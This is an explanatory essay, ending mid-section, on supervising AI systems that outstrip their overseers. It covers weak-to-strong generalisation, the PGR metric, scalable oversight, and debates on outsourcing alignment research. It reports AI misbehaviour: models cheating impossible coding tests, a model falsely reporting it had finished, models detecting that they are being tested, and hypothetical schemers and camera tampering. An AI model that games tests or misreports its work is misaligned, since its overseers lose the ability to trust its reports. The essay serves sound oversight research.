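# Supervising AI on problems the supervisor cannot pose or recognise as solved

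## What does weak-to-strong supervision assume about the task?

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a more capable AI model on labels or feedback from a less capable supervisor. Researchers study it as a small-scale stand-in for a situation they expect later, when people must train and oversee AI systems that know more than they do. The standard experiment assumes that the questions have already been written and that the supervisor only has to mark answers. Work at the edge of knowledge rarely comes with a list of questions, and a system doing superhuman research, strategy or engineering design may work on problems its overseers could not have written down and produce solutions they would not recognise. Researchers do not yet know whether methods that succeed in the standard experiment would also work in that situation.

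### Why people may become the weaker party

Developers steer chat models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses from a model, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. The developer then trains the chat model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This method depends on the people comparing responses being able to tell a good one from a bad one.

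Human supervisors won't be able to reliably judge some AI outputs. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper that set up this line of experiments, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer would be guessing whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, and whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. It is unclear what a model learns when the training signal is guesswork. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), calls people in this position "weak supervisors". Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper who later moved to Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers working with the models of late 2025 were still "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what the models produced. Once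 that stops being true on many tasks, he expects the work to feel like raising a test score without being able to look at the test or fully trust it.

One of two broad responses is to improve the supervision, an approach called scalable oversight. The term's meaning has changed over time. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a 2016 definition was about making limited human attention go further, while a 2022 one was about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The term now covers methods that help a limited supervisor judge work beyond its unaided ability, often with help from AI. One model might criticise another's answer, or split a problem into pieces small enough for a person to check. Anthropic's *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* described the results of an early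 study as an encouraging sign that researchers could investigate the problem with existing models. In October 2026, however, *Comprehension Audits* still could not point to any documented case of a frontier lab using such a protocol in production.

The other response is to accept that the supervision will be poor and hope the stronger model generalises past the flaws in that supervision. The OpenAI team tested whether it does. The two approaches can work together, since better labels give the stronger model more to generalise from.

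### A small model in the supervisor's chair

Nobody in 2023 had a broadly superhuman model to experiment on, so Burns and colleagues used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

A large model trained to reproduce a small model's labels may reproduce the mistakes too. With unlimited training data, naive training should produce perfect imitation. Weak-to-strong supervision could still work because a large pretrained model probably has a good grasp of the task already. For example, a model that can write complicated code presumably has some representation of whether code follows the user's instructions. If so, the supervisor only has to draw out the skill, not teach it, and somewhat unreliable labels might be enough. What a model has worked out but does not show in its ordinary output is usually called latent knowledge.

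The experiment takes three training runs. For the language tasks, the researchers split a dataset in half, such as a set of science exam questions with known answers.

1. They train the small model on the first half, using the true answers. This model is now the weak supervisor, and its accuracy on a separate test set is the weak performance. It then predicts answers for the second half of the data, and those predictions, errors and all, become the weak labels.
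2. They train the large model on the second half using only the weak labels. This is the strong student. It never sees a true answer during training, although the researchers use true answers to grade it afterwards.
3. They train another copy of the large model with true answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model could do if the supervision were perfect.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

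PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, and the PGR is 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling despite learning from bad labels, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

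In a side experiment on image recognition, the supervisor was AlexNet, a vision network from 2012, which classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. A classifier built on the features of a much better vision model reached 64.2% when it learned from AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when it learned from the true ones, for a PGR of about 0.42. A smaller student reached 60.7% and 63.7%, for a PGR of about 0.58. The smaller student recovered a larger share of its gap but was still less accurate. Because PGR is a share of a gap that varies in size, it makes little sense without the accuracies.

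The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute varied by up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 text-classification datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap without any special technique. On chess puzzles, students recovered anywhere from almost none of the gap, with the smallest supervisors, to more than 40%, when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, where the task was to predict which ChatGPT response people preferred, students usually recovered around 10% and almost never more than 20%.

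Some simple additions helped, most of all an extra term in the training objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median PGR on the text datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one that labelled its data, helped in chess but did little elsewhere. No method worked in every setting. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, and that people could now make measurable progress on the problem.

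Those models are now several generations old, and their results are mainly of historical interest. PGR is still used, however. In 2026, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a team of Claude agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a chat dataset where two human researchers had reached 0.23.

### Where the questions come from

Burns and colleagues begin their description of the method with a "task of interest", which they define as a dataset and a performance metric. So before the weak supervisor is involved, someone has already decided what is worth asking, written several thousand questions, and chosen how to score the answers.

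The format of the data left the supervisor little to do. The researchers turned every text dataset into yes-or-no items. A multiple-choice question with four options became four items, each pairing the question with one option and labelled by whether that option was right. The supervisor, a small model, therefore received a question and a candidate answer and returned a probability that the answer was right. It had already trained on the other half of the same dataset, so it had practised on similar questions.

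Chess required a bit more of the supervisor, which had to produce a move of its own. But the positions came from a public puzzle collection, so somebody had already established that each one contained something to find. That helps a lot, because in a real game nobody tells a player when to look for a sacrifice. In the reward-modelling data, the user's request and the competing responses existed before any labelling began.

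Theoretical work has the same structure and states it more explicitly. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) writes the true task as a distribution of answers Y given questions X, and the weak teacher as a distribution of answers Y′ given the same X. Representing a supervisor that was also weak at asking questions would require a separate X′.

Later experiments have changed the supervisor's role, but other people still compose the problems. The method in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) excludes weak labels that seem likely to do harm from training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student learns how much weight to give each member of a group of weak annotators. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has the supervisor write critiques instead of labels, on the argument that pointing out what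 might be wrong with an answer is easier than judging it. This change comes closest to what a human overseer does, though the critic still comments on attempts at benchmark problems.

PGR depends on the fixed questions too. Both the ceiling in the formula and the grading of the student require true answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that true answers will not exist for tasks that superhuman models solve and people cannot evaluate, but they use them for scientific purposes, which is reasonable in an experiment. The problem is worse for questions nobody has thought of, because there is no test set either, so none of the three accuracies in the formula exists. A PGR of 1 on every benchmark would show that the student had recovered all of the strong model's ability on the benchmark questions, but it would not measure the strong model's other abilities.

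This also partly explains why researchers have kept using fixed datasets. Without one, they could not measure performance gap recovered (PGR). Leike's *Alignment is not solved* includes weak-to-strong generalisation among the areas of alignment research that have become measurable because PGR provides a way to measure it.

### The differences the authors did list

Burns and colleagues were open about the ways in which their setup departs from the real problem, and named two main ones.

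The first difference, which the researchers called imitation saliency, is that future models will have trained on enormous amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. A model like that, trained on human labels, might learn to predict the labels a human would give, errors included. The large models in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models, and the larger they were, the less they copied the supervisor's mistakes. To test how much this might matter, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the weak model's answer. Average PGR on the text tasks fell from roughly 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from roughly 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. These near-total losses come from a deliberately extreme case.

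The other difference is pretraining leakage. The student, GPT-4, had very likely read science questions much like the ones in the test, along with people's answers, so its knowledge may have been unusually easy to draw out. Superhuman knowledge will not come from such human-written examples. The AlexNet experiment partly addressed this worry, because its student models had learned from unlabelled images and still outperformed their supervisor.

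Both items concern how a model gets from labels to knowledge when the question is already given. Neither covers a supervisor who cannot pose the task. An appendix lists further assumptions behind the paper's alignment plan, and this is not among them either: base models will not be deceptive, the elicited concepts will be robust enough and natural to future systems, progress will be gradual, moderately superhuman models will suffice, and nobody has to settle the philosophy of human values first. The paper describes the list as incomplete and invites others to find new disanalogies. The closest it comes to the problem is a wish to extend the methods to complicated generative tasks, in which the model composes something instead of classifying it, though someone would still be supplying the prompt.

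This is understandable given what the authors wanted to elicit, such as classifiers for safety, honesty, instruction-following and code security. Anyone can ask whether a program contains a backdoor, even someone who can't read code. Leike takes a similar approach in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where the problem he wants to solve is yes-or-no classification without access to the truth. His examples are whether a statement is true and whether a human was harmed somewhere in a long record of an agent's actions. A supervisor who needs only questions like these can pose them without much difficulty.

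But the plan that the 2023 paper adopts goes further than building classifiers. It aims to align a model well enough to automate alignment research, and then to have that model work out how to align systems far more capable than itself. Much of research is deciding what to ask. People can ask "is this safe?" and "is this true?" about anything a research system produces, but those questions don't determine what the system should work on.

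### Posing, judging and recognising

Posing a task, judging an answer and recognising a solution are separate abilities. Posing a task means stating a problem precisely enough to ask for an answer. Judging an answer means telling whether it is correct, given both the question and the answer. Recognising a solution means telling, when shown an answer, whether it solves a problem worth solving, which may include working out what the problem was. The weak supervisor in the 2023 experiments is bad at judging answers, but the design never requires it to pose tasks or recognise solutions.

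Putting these abilities together gives four cases. Which case a problem falls into depends on who the supervisor is and what tools they have.

A supervisor can both pose and check some problems. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, which a schoolchild can understand. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of it in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies each step. Someone who cannot follow any of the proof can still rely on the result, provided a competent person has confirmed that the formal statement at the top matches Fermat's theorem.

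Other problems are easy to pose and very hard to check. "Will this model take harmful actions once we deploy it?" is a clear question, but the direct way to answer it would be to put the model somewhere it could do serious damage and watch, which risks the harm we want to prevent. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute in April 2026, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". The million lines of code are hard to check for a different reason, since no reviewer could get through them.

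A supervisor may be unable to pose some problems but still recognise them once somebody shows them. Weak-to-strong supervision is itself a reasonable example. Burns and colleagues remark that for years it was unclear how to study the alignment of superhuman models by experiment. Earlier work was either largely theoretical or had people supervising models weaker than themselves. Then someone proposed letting a small model stand in for the person. Other researchers could see at once what the proposal was for, and Burns and colleagues had published it at a leading machine-learning conference by 2024. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), another paper from the UK institute, uses this idea and PGR to illustrate what AI agents might come up with at a later stage of automation. If a model had given the idea to a team in 2021, they would have known what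 to do with it, even though they could not have asked for it. But people did think of it, so the example shows only that recognising can be much easier than posing, not that ideas from superhuman systems would be nearly as easy to understand.

The remaining case, where the supervisor can neither pose the problem nor recognise the solution, is hard to illustrate because we can pose any problem we can describe. One way around this is to imagine a less capable supervisor. Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results by having third-graders supervise the strongest current models. A nine-year-old overseeing a cryptographer would not think to ask whether a cipher leaks its key through small differences in how long it takes to run. If shown a fix for that leak, the child would see changed code but not know that the change mattered. Bowkis and colleagues describe the equivalent for adult experts,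 a solution to the alignment of superintelligence that rests on concepts alien to human ones, or on rules of thumb learned from patterns across more data than any person could take in.

The literature more often divides tasks into crisp and fuzzy, terms that come from a 2024 essay by Leike. As Bowkis and colleagues define them, a crisp task has clear criteria of success on which experts reliably agree, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may differ over the result. Deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy, and so is saying what objects are in a photograph, although people are good at the latter. Bowkis and colleagues use a separate term, "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", for those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, draws a related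 distinction based on how people evaluate research. At the easy end he puts what he calls "number-go-up" work, where the only question is whether a metric improved. Raising PGR on a given dataset is work of that kind, but choosing PGR as the metric to raise was not.

A fuzzy task can still be easy to pose. The question "Which of these two replies is less offensive?" is fuzzy but takes no effort to ask. Fuzziness is still a serious obstacle. Of the three settings Burns and colleagues studied in 2023, reward modelling was the fuzziest and had the poorest results, though they leave the cause as an open question. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's scalable oversight researchers spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress.

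The two difficulties occur together in ordinary work. A commenter under Leike's post objects that every long task that looks crisp is full of small judgements. A model writing a new codebase for an experiment decides how to lay out the code, which quantities to plot, and which patterns in the results look interesting enough to mention. The person who assigned the work posed only the original question, so the model poses and answers these others itself, and most of them will never come up in the review.

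## Would an overseer who cannot pose the problem notice a bad answer?

An overseer who cannot think of the right questions could still supervise an AI system reasonably well if they could reliably spot bad answers. The system could propose both the problems and the solutions, and the overseer could send work back until something deserved to pass. This fails if the ignorance that keeps people from posing a problem also keeps them from noticing that a solution is wrong.

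### Knowing when the search is over

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates and a young aristocrat named Meno try to say what virtue is. After several of Meno's definitions fail, Socrates admits that he doesn't know either and proposes that they look for the answer together. Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognise it if he came across it. Philosophers call this Meno's paradox, and it applies both to posing a question and to recognising the answer.

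Socrates replies that the soul already knows everything and only has to recollect it, and he demonstrates this with an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry. A square with two-foot sides has an area of four square feet, and Socrates asks how long the sides would be if the area were doubled. The boy says four feet, then sees with some prompting that this gives sixteen square feet, not eight. He tries three feet and gets nine. Finally Socrates draws the diagonals, and the boy agrees that a square built on the diagonal has the right area. The boy could not have set this problem, yet he recognises both of his mistakes because he can count squares. But Socrates supplied both the question and the drawing that contained the answer.

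Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, argued in a 1976 note that searchers can escape the paradox without a procedure for finding the thing, as long as they can test whether a candidate is what they want. Someone who wants a factor of 8,051 may have no idea where to look, but can try one number after another and will recognise 83 as a factor when they reach it.

Many problems don't come with a test like that, as Simon explained in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). A well-structured problem has, among other things, a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way of applying it. Designing a house has neither at the outset. The client's brief doesn't settle what counts as a good house, and nobody could list all the possible designs in advance. Requirements come to mind as the architect works, because each partial design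 raises questions the brief didn't cover. By the end the architect has something like a list of tests, but only from working on the problem. Simon thought much of the effort people call problem solving goes into giving problems structure.

If an AI system poses the problem, its overseer receives the answer without having done the work that would have taught them what to check.

### The client who wants seven perpendicular lines

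John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that this kind of ignorance is the main obstacle to handing such research to an AI. He starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

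Wentworth thinks people who ask AI to solve alignment would be in the client's position. They wouldn't know what they need, what to ask for, or whether their request makes sense. A well-meaning expert might ignore the nonsense in the request and do the right thing, but might also guess wrongly at what the client wants. Each side may also wrongly believe it has understood the other. A less scrupulous expert can deliver something that looks right and conceal the problems, which may be more profitable.

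The sketch is also too optimistic, because it already has a real expert in the room. A client who doesn't understand the subject has to find one, and telling experts from charlatans and confident fools takes some expertise. Wentworth borrows an observation from the programmer and investor Paul Graham that a company can't get beautiful products just by hiring a great designer, because people without taste can't recognise one and can't rely on prizes, which tend to follow fashion. With AI, the equivalent of hiring is choosing which behaviour to train or prompt. If people rate a model's alignment research during RLHF and can't tell expert thinking from a good imitation, they will reinforce both.

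Wentworth expects that the client often won't know that the work has failed. A client who knew could at least try again. Engineers usually make progress by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, and a client who doesn't notice the failure can't do this.

In Wentworth's example, a person asks a GPT model whether people will like the results of a plan it has just suggested. The reply is a prediction of what text would follow such a question on the internet, not the model's best guess about the future. A team with tools for inspecting the model's internals confirms that it is only predicting text, and their boss concludes that its answer is trustworthy because it isn't trying to deceive anyone. The example is dated, because developers now train chat models to answer questions and not merely to continue web pages. Wentworth also expected real failures to be subtler, and guessed that at least 30%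 of the people who hope to outsource alignment would catch this one. Still, the mistake could easily recur in another form. The team was right that the model wasn't being deceptive, but the boss needed to know whether the reply had anything to do with how the plan would turn out.

Most proposals for automating alignment research try to make the expert more capable or more honest, and neither helps a client who asks for the wrong thing. Better user interfaces might help a bit. Wentworth recalls a story about an aeroplane whose levers for the flaps and landing gear were identical and adjacent. Pilots kept retracting the wheels as they came in to land, until someone put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. But whoever designed that fix already knew which mistake to prevent. Wentworth favours having clients learn the subject, and he thinks even partial knowledge helps, since someone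 who has thought about failures other than deception is more likely to ask the question the boss failed to ask.

### People buy expert work all the time

A commenter under the post objected that this argument proves far too much, since most white-collar jobs involve outsourced mental work. Tim Cook could not do all the thinking behind an iPhone, and the chief executive of Boeing could not design a whole aeroplane. Buyers manage because it is often easier to be confident that work is right than to do it.

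Wentworth gives several explanations for why these purchases succeed. Sometimes the buyer could have done the work and is just saving time. Some work exists only to keep up appearances, so it doesn't need to succeed. Many products are standardised, like a simple will or mortgage, so other experts can spot bad work even when clients can't. For example, placebos fool patients, but doctors have at least some idea which of their colleagues' treatments should work. He expects trouble with bespoke work. His uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to write an app to track customers and got a mess.

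Another commenter objected that nobody needs to code to see that an app is slow and buggy, and Wentworth agreed that his uncle had noticed. But his uncle could not pick out a competent developer beforehand, or afford to keep paying for complete apps until one turned out well. So the story supports the claim about telling experts from impostors but counts against the claim about invisible failure. With AI, another attempt may cost little, so a client who can recognise a bad app could keep asking for a new one. Wentworth suspects that his uncle also doesn't realise how much better the app could have been. That is a limitation, but a much milder one than mistaking a failure for a success.

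He answers that Boeing's planes are probably "wildly suboptimal all over the place". Perhaps they are, but passengers can tell that they fly. A third commenter tried to generalise from cases like this, proposing that a buyer without expertise can outsource a project if an outsider can easily verify success, the buyer can credibly offer a reward for it, and somebody is able to do it. President Kennedy did not have to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home. Louis XV, who died of smallpox, could have offered a fortune for a vaccine, but his doctors had no standard way to find out whether a medicine worked. Wentworth roughly agreed with this rule, which is close to Simon's point that a searcher needs a test but not a method.

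### Whether checking is easier than producing

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, found Wentworth's post uncharitable because it doesn't engage with the main reason for hope, which is that people can validate ideas more easily than they can generate them. If this were mostly false, she argues, open debate wouldn't work at all, and someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. She doesn't think we live in that world. But her optimism is conditional. Even if developers trained an AI system to explain its answers as helpfully as possible, people who can't judge alignment research couldn't test whether that training had carried over to alignment research. Kosoy also worries that a reckless lab would ask its own AI for advice and carry out the overconfident plan it got back.

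Jan Leike applies the principle to code in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding bugs in a large codebase, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can check it far more easily than they could have found it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, made the same argument to Wentworth in an earlier exchange. He wrote that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but usually quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it does. He asked sceptics for an example of a vulnerability that people struggle to confirm even after being shown it.

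A reviewer who confirms ten reported bugs knows that the code had at least ten, but has learned little about whether there is an eleventh. To call the code safe, the reviewer has to believe that it safely handles every input an attacker might try, and no single line of code can prove that.

Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples if they existed, so not having seen one is weak evidence. As indirect support, he cited juries' notoriously unreliable verdicts, which suggest to him that ordinary people often can't verify a flaw in one lawyer's case when the other lawyer points it out. Someone replied that juries may be unreliable for quite different reasons, which seems right, but nobody in the exchange had any measurements.

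Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which tries to trace his many disagreements with Christiano to a single source. He predicts that if he closely researched almost any object in his house, such as his keyboard, water bottle or fridge, he would find a flaw that he had overlooked and would gladly have paid to fix. For example, a desk and screen may hold the user's neck at a bad angle. The user adjusts without thinking and has a sore neck hours later, with no obvious cause. Since buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to remove them.

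Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the post argues against the wrong claim. Christiano's side needs checking to be easier than producing, and that can be true even if checking is hard. Shah doesn't much care whether a fridge has flaws that nobody noticed, unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Elsewhere in the comments, Wentworth argues that the difficulty still matters, because if people need a system to have a certain property in order to survive it, and they can't verify that property, they can't safely outsource its alignment, no matter how many other properties they can check. Shah's comparison is a good reason to expect people to get more done with AI help than without it. But it doesn't establish when they can rely on the result, and an overlooked flaw is a much bigger problem in a superhuman system than in a fridge.

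The comments also discuss whether answers are easier to check than to find. Computer scientists use the name NP, roughly, for the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most believe that some of these problems are far harder to solve than to check. One commenter noted that this is less impressive than it sounds, because it only covers problems that are easy to check. Finding the fridge that is best for you by your own long-term values is not one of those problems. If an AI system gave you a purported proof that a particular fridge was best, you would have to confirm that its assumptions about your values were correct, and you may not understand your values well enough to do that. Another commenter replied that the fridge question isn't a difficult problem in the mathematical sense, because it isn't a mathematical problem until somebody states it formally. That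 is correct, and it is also why you can't check the answer, since you never managed to write down the question.

### Would people do any better on their own?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, questioned whether the argument gives any reason to prefer solving alignment without AI, since people too confused to recognise a good alignment idea would also fail to solve alignment by themselves. A related comment made the optimistic case by treating AI help as roughly equivalent to more time. If today's researchers would succeed given a lot more time, they are reasonably likely to succeed given many AI systems of about human level.

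Wentworth's reply to this objection is that expertise isn't fixed. People who work on a problem get better at judging solutions to it, and can then hand over more of the work. They can't skip this stage by outsourcing the checking too and reviewing only the plan for it. He says the client in the sketch should stop inventing such schemes and go draw some lines on paper. This fits Simon's account of the architect, who learned what to test for by designing.

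Carlsmith points out that reviewers usually have good evidence that a human colleague was honestly trying to get the research right, but may have much less evidence of this kind about a model. Judgement that is good enough for reviewing human research might therefore not be good enough for AI research of the same quality.

Ignorant clients often get good work when they can test it themselves or rely on other people's tests, so Wentworth's argument doesn't establish that they generally get bad work. The argument is much stronger for bespoke work whose failures are hard to see and which no independent experts can judge either. Aligning systems much smarter than people may well be work of that kind, since no such systems exist yet to test a solution on. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), Joshua Clymer sums up the worry as "garbage-in, garbage-out"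 and hopes that good generalisation from training will address it.

### Mistakes that get past the reviewers

Bowkis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in May 2026 by looking at the tasks that make up alignment research. They assume that the AI agents doing the research are not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. The agents study the next generation of AI, and people combine the findings into an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming either. If the estimate is reassuring, the developer deploys the model. Bowkis and colleagues worry that the estimate could be persuasive but badly wrong, even without sabotage.

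Making such an estimate involves some fuzzy, hard-to-supervise tasks that people systematically misjudge. One is deciding what a model's behaviour in honesty tests implies about its behaviour in the world. Another is judging which research directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. An agent that learns these tasks from human approval will pick up its reviewers' mistakes, and reviewers with the same blind spots will approve its work.

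Human science has this weakness too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics recovers from such errors because people keep testing ideas. Psychology recovers less reliably because its hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, the decisive test is to deploy the model, and a bad result could be a catastrophe. Unlike Wentworth's client, who may never learn that the work was bad, people might find out, but too late to try again.

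Human researchers also make mistakes that their colleagues miss, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI research to be worse. The most convincing is optimisation pressure. Training on human feedback removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the others. Suppose a hundred research reports contain ten easy errors and ten hard ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones. They find ten errors in total. If training eliminated exactly those ten, one easy error and nine hard ones would remain, and the next review would find about two. The number of errors would have halved, but the number that reviewers found would have fallen by about four-fifths. These numbers are invented, and real training is less tidy, but the reviewers' confidence would rise faster than the quality of the work.

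AI agents may also make mistakes that people don't expect. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test could read the name and realise it was being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not look for it. This mistake isn't very alarming on its own, because it is easy to search for once someone has seen it. A subtler leak would be harder to catch. Models can sometimes work out who wrote a text from faint stylistic clues, and they may be able to spot a test in ways that no reviewer would think to check.

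Agents can also write more research than people can read carefully, and hurried reviewers miss more errors. Copies of the same model may make the same errors, which makes it harder to combine their findings. If people can't follow the arguments behind a solution for superhuman systems, they will find no errors when they review them. This last possibility is the most serious and the most speculative.

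The choice of metrics can also introduce errors. At present people mostly invent the metrics, such as PGR, and agents try to improve the scores. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents eventually to propose metrics too, while people act somewhat like a funding body that evaluates the results of its grants. An overseer who would catch an agent cheating on a good metric may still not notice that a proposed metric is flawed. If nobody notices, all the research that optimises for that metric inherits the flaw.

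The paper's evidence from current models is suggestive but doesn't settle how common undetected errors are. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. Both models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. The testers could catch all these failures because they had set the tasks and knew nobody could complete them. An overseer who didn't know the task was impossible would have received a report of success.

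Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and they claim only that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than equivalent human research. Counting the errors reviewers catch doesn't show how many they miss. Measuring that would take test tasks whose answers the experimenters know and the reviewers don't.

### Where human judgement has a good record

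Carlsmith is more hopeful, mainly because he divides the work by how people evaluate it. He considers AI systems that do alignment research about as well as the best human experts, a lower bar than superhuman research, and he too begins by assuming they aren't scheming.

The worry that an overseer will miss a bad answer is weakest when the agent's task is to improve a metric. The overseer can rerun the test to check that a model's error rate fell without understanding how the agent reduced it. Somebody still has to check whether the agent cheated, and the metric may be a poor one, but an overseer with a sound metric will notice most bad answers.

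Carlsmith calls the next domain normal science. Researchers in biology or physics ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret the result, and what to try next. These questions are fuzzier, but scientists have judged such work fairly well, with much expert consensus and clear progress. He attributes this to feedback from experiments and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. Researchers who lack these struggle more, such as neuroscientists, who have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists, who often can't run controlled experiments. Much alignment research looks like normal science to him, and in such work an overseer doesn't need to have come up with an idea to judge it. If an agent proposes a strange hypothesis that correctly predicts the next ten experiments, the overseer has good reason to take it seriously.

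People have a much poorer record with conceptual work, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where they argue about questions that no experiment settles. Carlsmith believes they make progress, but he also sees widespread, persistent disagreement that is hard to resolve. Some alignment work is conceptual too, including identifying new threats, choosing an overall strategy, and criticising proposals that nobody can test yet. Carlsmith thinks frontier models are already decent at philosophy, so getting models to produce conceptual work may be less difficult than knowing which of it to believe.

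When people can't evaluate a piece of work directly, they can sometimes evaluate the process that produced it. In Carlsmith's example, a reader who can't follow the equations in a string theory textbook may still trust it because of what they know about the professors who wrote it. Wentworth's client does something similar by asking for references, though Graham's remark about design prizes is a warning that references can mislead. For an AI system, the equivalent evidence would come from its behaviour on tasks people can judge and from tools that inspect its internals.

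Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first, then using it to develop and test better ways of judging conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI researcher as good as top human researchers won't require major conceptual advances that people can't test. The plan depends on keeping the two kinds of work reasonably separate, and Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this is possible. Tasks that seem clear-cut can involve small conceptual judgements. For example, an agent that probes a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for. Carlsmith grants that making a safety case is partly conceptual work, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one assessment of risk.

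He also finds economic incentives reassuring, because companies want to automate many kinds of work that are hard to evaluate and so have strong reasons to solve the evaluation problem in general. The computer scientist Wei Dai is less reassured. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, he points out that research on making AI more capable is ultimately judged by objective measures such as revenue or, later, chip and electricity production, and that researchers can recover from failure and try again, whereas alignment can be judged only by fallible humans. Companies have good reason to catch errors that their customers will eventually notice, but it is less clear that they have as strong a reason to catch an error in a safety estimate, which customers may never see.

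An agent asked to make a model more honest might report a higher score on an honesty benchmark, which anyone can check by running the benchmark again. If the agent also explains the improvement, a competent reviewer can look for a confounding factor and ask for another experiment. But the reviewer can only think and argue about the conceptual question of whether the benchmark captures the kind of dishonesty that would matter in a far more capable model. An overseer who never thought of that question could check everything else in the report and find no mistakes.

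## Does training on questions people can ask carry over to ones they cannot?

Training might help where review fails. Suppose developers reward a model only for its answers to questions that people can both ask and check. If the model learns to give its best account of the facts, it should keep doing so on questions too hard for anyone to check, and it might even bring up things nobody thought to ask about. But it might learn to give the answers its graders would accept. Both habits produce the same answers on every question the graders can check.

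### The diamond in the vault

The standard example of this problem comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which imagines a high-security building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's machinery through sequences of actions that are often too complicated for the owners to follow. A model predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system looks for actions whose predicted video they would rate highly.

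The video may look good only because someone has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. But to predict that video correctly, the model must somehow have inferred that the camera would stop showing what was in the room. To draw out this latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues add a second output to the model, called the reporter, which uses the model's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

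People can't train the reporter on the most complicated cases, because they would often mislabel the answers. The obvious plan is to train it on simpler cases, where a weak AI operates the vault and people can see everything that happens, and hope that its honesty carries over.

An appendix sets out this training as a short program. Each round draws a recorded case, made up of the camera footage before the actions, the actions themselves, and the footage afterwards. A human looks at the case and poses a question, in a step named pose_question. According to a comment in the code, the question "should be one a human thinks can be answered unambiguously". The reporter answers it using the prediction model's internal description of the case, and a human scores the answer.

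A question therefore enters the training only if a person thought of it and believed it had a clear answer. The person sees the footage and the actions but not the model's internal description, so questions that would occur only to someone with the model's understanding are never included in the training.

### Two reporters with the same score

To show how the plan could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the model and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which ones depend probabilistically on which others. The model's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The person's has more familiar variables, such as the diamond's location, which might be "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack".

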